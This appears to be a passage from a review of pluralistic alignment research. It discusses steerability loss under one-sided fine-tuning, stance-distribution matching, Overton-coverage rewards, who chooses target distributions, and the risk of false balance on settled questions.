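A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it identifies that answer but doesn't give it. In these experiments, recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Much less often, the model recognised the right action but chose the other.

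The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only to recognise which action matches which side. As the table shows, steerability recovered to 95% while the default mostly stayed in place. Free-form steerability also rose slightly above its original level. This suggests that developers can keep a default they want and still let users override it. The repair was incomplete, though, as one of the twelve copies kept its default on only 35% of questions, and another gave valid free-form answers only 21% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other.

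The models may still have understood the opposing view. Training always rewarded the same kind of action from each pair, so a model that learned to pick that action whatever the prompt asked would fail both tests without having forgotten anything. Two results support this explanation: the models could still argue for the other side in free-form answers, and recognition came back after a few training steps.

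Recognition and steerability can also change in opposite directions. Dierking and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with political survey questions, training models toward the majority answers of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%.

The training signal in all these experiments is artificial because every fine-tuning label pushes toward one side of one value, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many goals and may contain few examples about any particular value. The researchers chose this design to isolate a cause and say it isn't meant to describe deployed models. Each setting also has only one training run. The study therefore shows that one-sided training can damage steerability, but not how much it has done so in commercial models. The film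 query is probably an easier case, because "the budget is only for the thrillers" specifies exactly what to do, while the model has to work out what "prioritise individual autonomy" means in each situation.

### Stance-distribution matching

Recognition training leaves the default narrow. To widen it, Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear, and add a penalty for missing that target:

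$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is how often the model expresses each perspective, $q$ is the target, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the new penalty. If ordinary reward training would produce the frequencies $p_R$, the best solution is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_R(s)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}}\; q(s)^{\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}}$$

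for each perspective $s$, a compromise between the two. To see why, recall that maximising the first two terms amounts to staying close to the ordinary optimum. The distance from that optimum has two parts: how far the frequencies of the perspectives have moved, and how far the responses within each perspective have changed. The new penalty depends only on the frequencies, so there is nothing to gain from changing the responses within a perspective. It also makes no difference how many ways there are to phrase each view, which was a weakness of MARA.

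Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer A to B, the model initially gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta = 0.1$. Ordinary training raises the probability of A to 98.3%. With a 60/40 target, it rises to 90% if $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 68% if $\lambda = 1$. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta$ is reduced almost to zero, the probability of A is still only 69%, whereas ordinary training would eliminate B.

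The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two judge models. One classifies whether a prompt engages the value in question, and the other scores each response on the scale from 1 to 7. The trainer keeps a running count of recent scores and adds $\log q(s) - \log \hat p(s)$ to the reward, where $q(s)$ is the target frequency of score $s$ and $\hat p(s)$ is its estimated frequency. A stance that appears less often than the target therefore gets extra reward.

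The researchers ran two tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each, they rewarded one side of one value and set a target for another value.

| Rewarded side | Default on that side | Value with a target | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive achievement | 43% → 97% | Acceptance of hierarchy | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% → 91% | Individualism | 1.12 → 0.67 |

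Both models moved closer to their targets while still collapsing on the rewarded value. In the second test, most of the gain came from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. This drop isn't clearly an improvement, because the judge rates a response as neutral when it gives both sides real weight. Both targets gave neutral answers a share of zero, so the training discouraged the kind of answer that covers several views, the counterpart of answer C. A developer could easily set a different target, but the example shows how much that choice affects which answers the training favors.

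The method also pools the scores from all relevant prompts, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by always favouring hierarchy at work and always favouring equality at home. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the mix across prompts matters more in practice than giving different answers to the same request. That makes sense if the concern is a model's influence on society as a whole, but it doesn't help a person who asks one question and gets only one side. The researchers call the tests preliminary and leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

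### Rewarding a response for the views it covers

An early system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), left the main model unchanged and added several smaller models, each trained on one community's texts. As *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) explains, the main model can summarise all their comments, follow one of them, or combine the models' probabilities for the next token. Combining probabilities requires a weight for each community, much as reward ensembles need a weight for each reward function. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that combining probabilities also relies on the strong, hard-to-test assumption that each small model represents its community well.

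Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a single model to cover the views by itself:

1. They start from a dataset of social situations with relevant values, rights and duties, which a model wrote and people reviewed. They remove near-duplicates and make sure that every situation has at least five distinct views.
2. They fine-tune the model on examples that list the views one by one and then summarise them in a paragraph.
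3. During reinforcement learning, a similarity model compares each listed view with each reference view. A pair counts only if each is the other's best remaining match and their similarity is at least 0.70. Both then leave the pool, so the model can't earn credit twice for one view.
4. The reward is up to 1.5 for the share of reference views covered, up to 0.3 for listing views that differ from each other, and up to 0.2 for the format. GRPO does the rest.

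Suppose there are five reference views, and the response lists four different views, three of which match a reference. It covers 60% of the references, which earns 1.2, and gets the full 0.3 for distinctness. Without the distinctness reward, responses kept getting longer, because a model can raise its coverage by writing more.

The trained models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. In the table, the first score is the average probability, according to a classifier, that a response expresses a reference view. The second is the share of opinion groups that a response covers on OP-Bench, a set of 60 questions with opinions from real users. The prompted models were instructed to discuss several perspectives.

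| Model | Reference views expressed | Opinion groups covered (OP-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 39.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2% | 44.1% |

Training clearly helped, but the lead over GPT-5.4 in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because the references there come from the same source as the training data. They consist of values, rights and duties, whereas the prompt for GPT-5.4 suggested historical, technical and economic viewpoints, among others. On OP-Bench, which takes its opinions from a different source, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, and the trained 3-billion-parameter model scored below *Modular Pluralism*.

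Fu and colleagues also changed what OP-Bench measures. Under the original prompt, the judge decides whether a person would feel that the whole response represents their view. Under the new one, the judge decides whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches that view. The new test is fairer to a response that covers many views but easier to pass, since someone who finds their opinion seventh on a list may not feel represented. Even on this easier test, no model covered half of the opinion groups.

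A cautious, moderate answer doesn't cover the different perspectives either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites Poole-Dayan and colleagues' finding that models with higher Overton scores tend to be somewhat less politically neutral.

### Who chooses the target or the range of views

Each of these methods needs a person to decide what counts as success. Dierking and colleagues made up their two target distributions for the experiment and leave the choice of real ones to future work. Fu and colleagues took their reference views from a model, and warn that these may lean toward the values of majority groups despite human review. If a view is missing from the references, the model being trained gets no reward for including it.

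This gap has existed since the three definitions of pluralism were proposed in 2024, when Sorensen and colleagues called for more discussion of what to align models to and how far users should be able to customise them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, still list as open who should choose the rule for combining preferences and how other people could contest that choice. Writing down principles for a model to follow doesn't resolve the problem, because societies also disagree about the principles. An and Du add that a model that adapts closely to small groups may protect their values but may also make those groups easier to manipulate.

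Surveys can supply a target, but the developer still has to choose which population to match. A model with users in many countries could match each country, each religion or everyone together, and each choice gives a different target. Smaller groups also have fewer respondents, so their figures are less certain. Little research on Overton pluralism addresses this choice. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that tie a pluralistic goal to data from real people, only four of which concerned Overton pluralism. None of those four checked whether the range of reasonable views differs between countries or social groups.

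A survey also doesn't determine which views a model ought to express. If 30% of a population believes that wives should obey their husbands, a model that matches the population will give that advice 30% of the time. A developer who finds this unacceptable has to depart from the survey and choose the target again. This is a good reason to publish the target, so that people can at least see it and object. Wu and Bodhwani note that a narrow distribution is appropriate where people largely agree, so a lack of variety is not by itself a sign of failure.

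### When listing views becomes false balance

People disagree about some questions that the evidence has settled. The answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" is no, and a response that presents "yes" as a reasonable position would mislead the reader.

Fu and colleagues' training data gives a model no practice at recognising questions that have few legitimate answers. They discarded situations with only one or two views and added views to those with three or four until there were five, so every training example rewards a long list. Their reward also does not penalise extra views, as long as they differ from the others. Saparina and Lapata, by contrast, included clear requests and reduced the reward for extra answers to them. Asked about playing video games when there is no work to do, one of Fu and colleagues' trained models gave ten perspectives, including a right to privacy and a duty to contribute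 to society. The padding is harmless in that case, but the same habit would do damage on a medical question. Fu and colleagues did not test questions with settled answers. Their prompts all ask for an analysis of a topic, so the habit may not extend to plain factual questions.

In stance-distribution matching, only prompts that engage the chosen value count toward the target. But the relevance judge selects prompts that people at opposite ends of the value would tend to answer differently, and people also disagree this way about facts. The filter would need a second test for whether the evidence already settles the question.

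Many real questions are partly about facts and partly about priorities. Whether a city should expand car-free streets depends partly on what happened to traffic and shops in other cities, and partly on how much weight to give to people who can't walk far. A good response would state the evidence once and then set out the different priorities. A reward for coverage doesn't encourage this, because it depends only on whether a view appears, not on whether the claims supporting it are true. A sensible first step would be to add questions with a single correct answer to the training data and penalise extra views on them.

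### When the user simply meant one thing

A person who types the film query has a particular list in mind, and what other users want matters only as a clue to that list. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that a model can match a population well and still give a particular user the wrong response. With a 60/40 target, stance-distribution matching would at best reproduce the mix of A and B, which serves users worse than always giving A. Because the method pools prompts, it might not even reproduce that mix for this query. It could give A to every user of this query and B to every user of some other query about budgets.

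Covering the views, as answer C does, works better. But the film query has two readings, and each leads to a list that the user can check. Training with a reward that favours five or more views and doesn't penalise extra ones would produce far more text than this user wants. The formats that pair each reading with its answer suit this query better.

Steerability is the most important property for both kinds of prompt. The model needs to comply whether a user adds "only the thrillers" or asks for the collectivist view. Developers could easily test this after each training stage by explicitly giving the model each known reading of a request and checking whether the answer changes.
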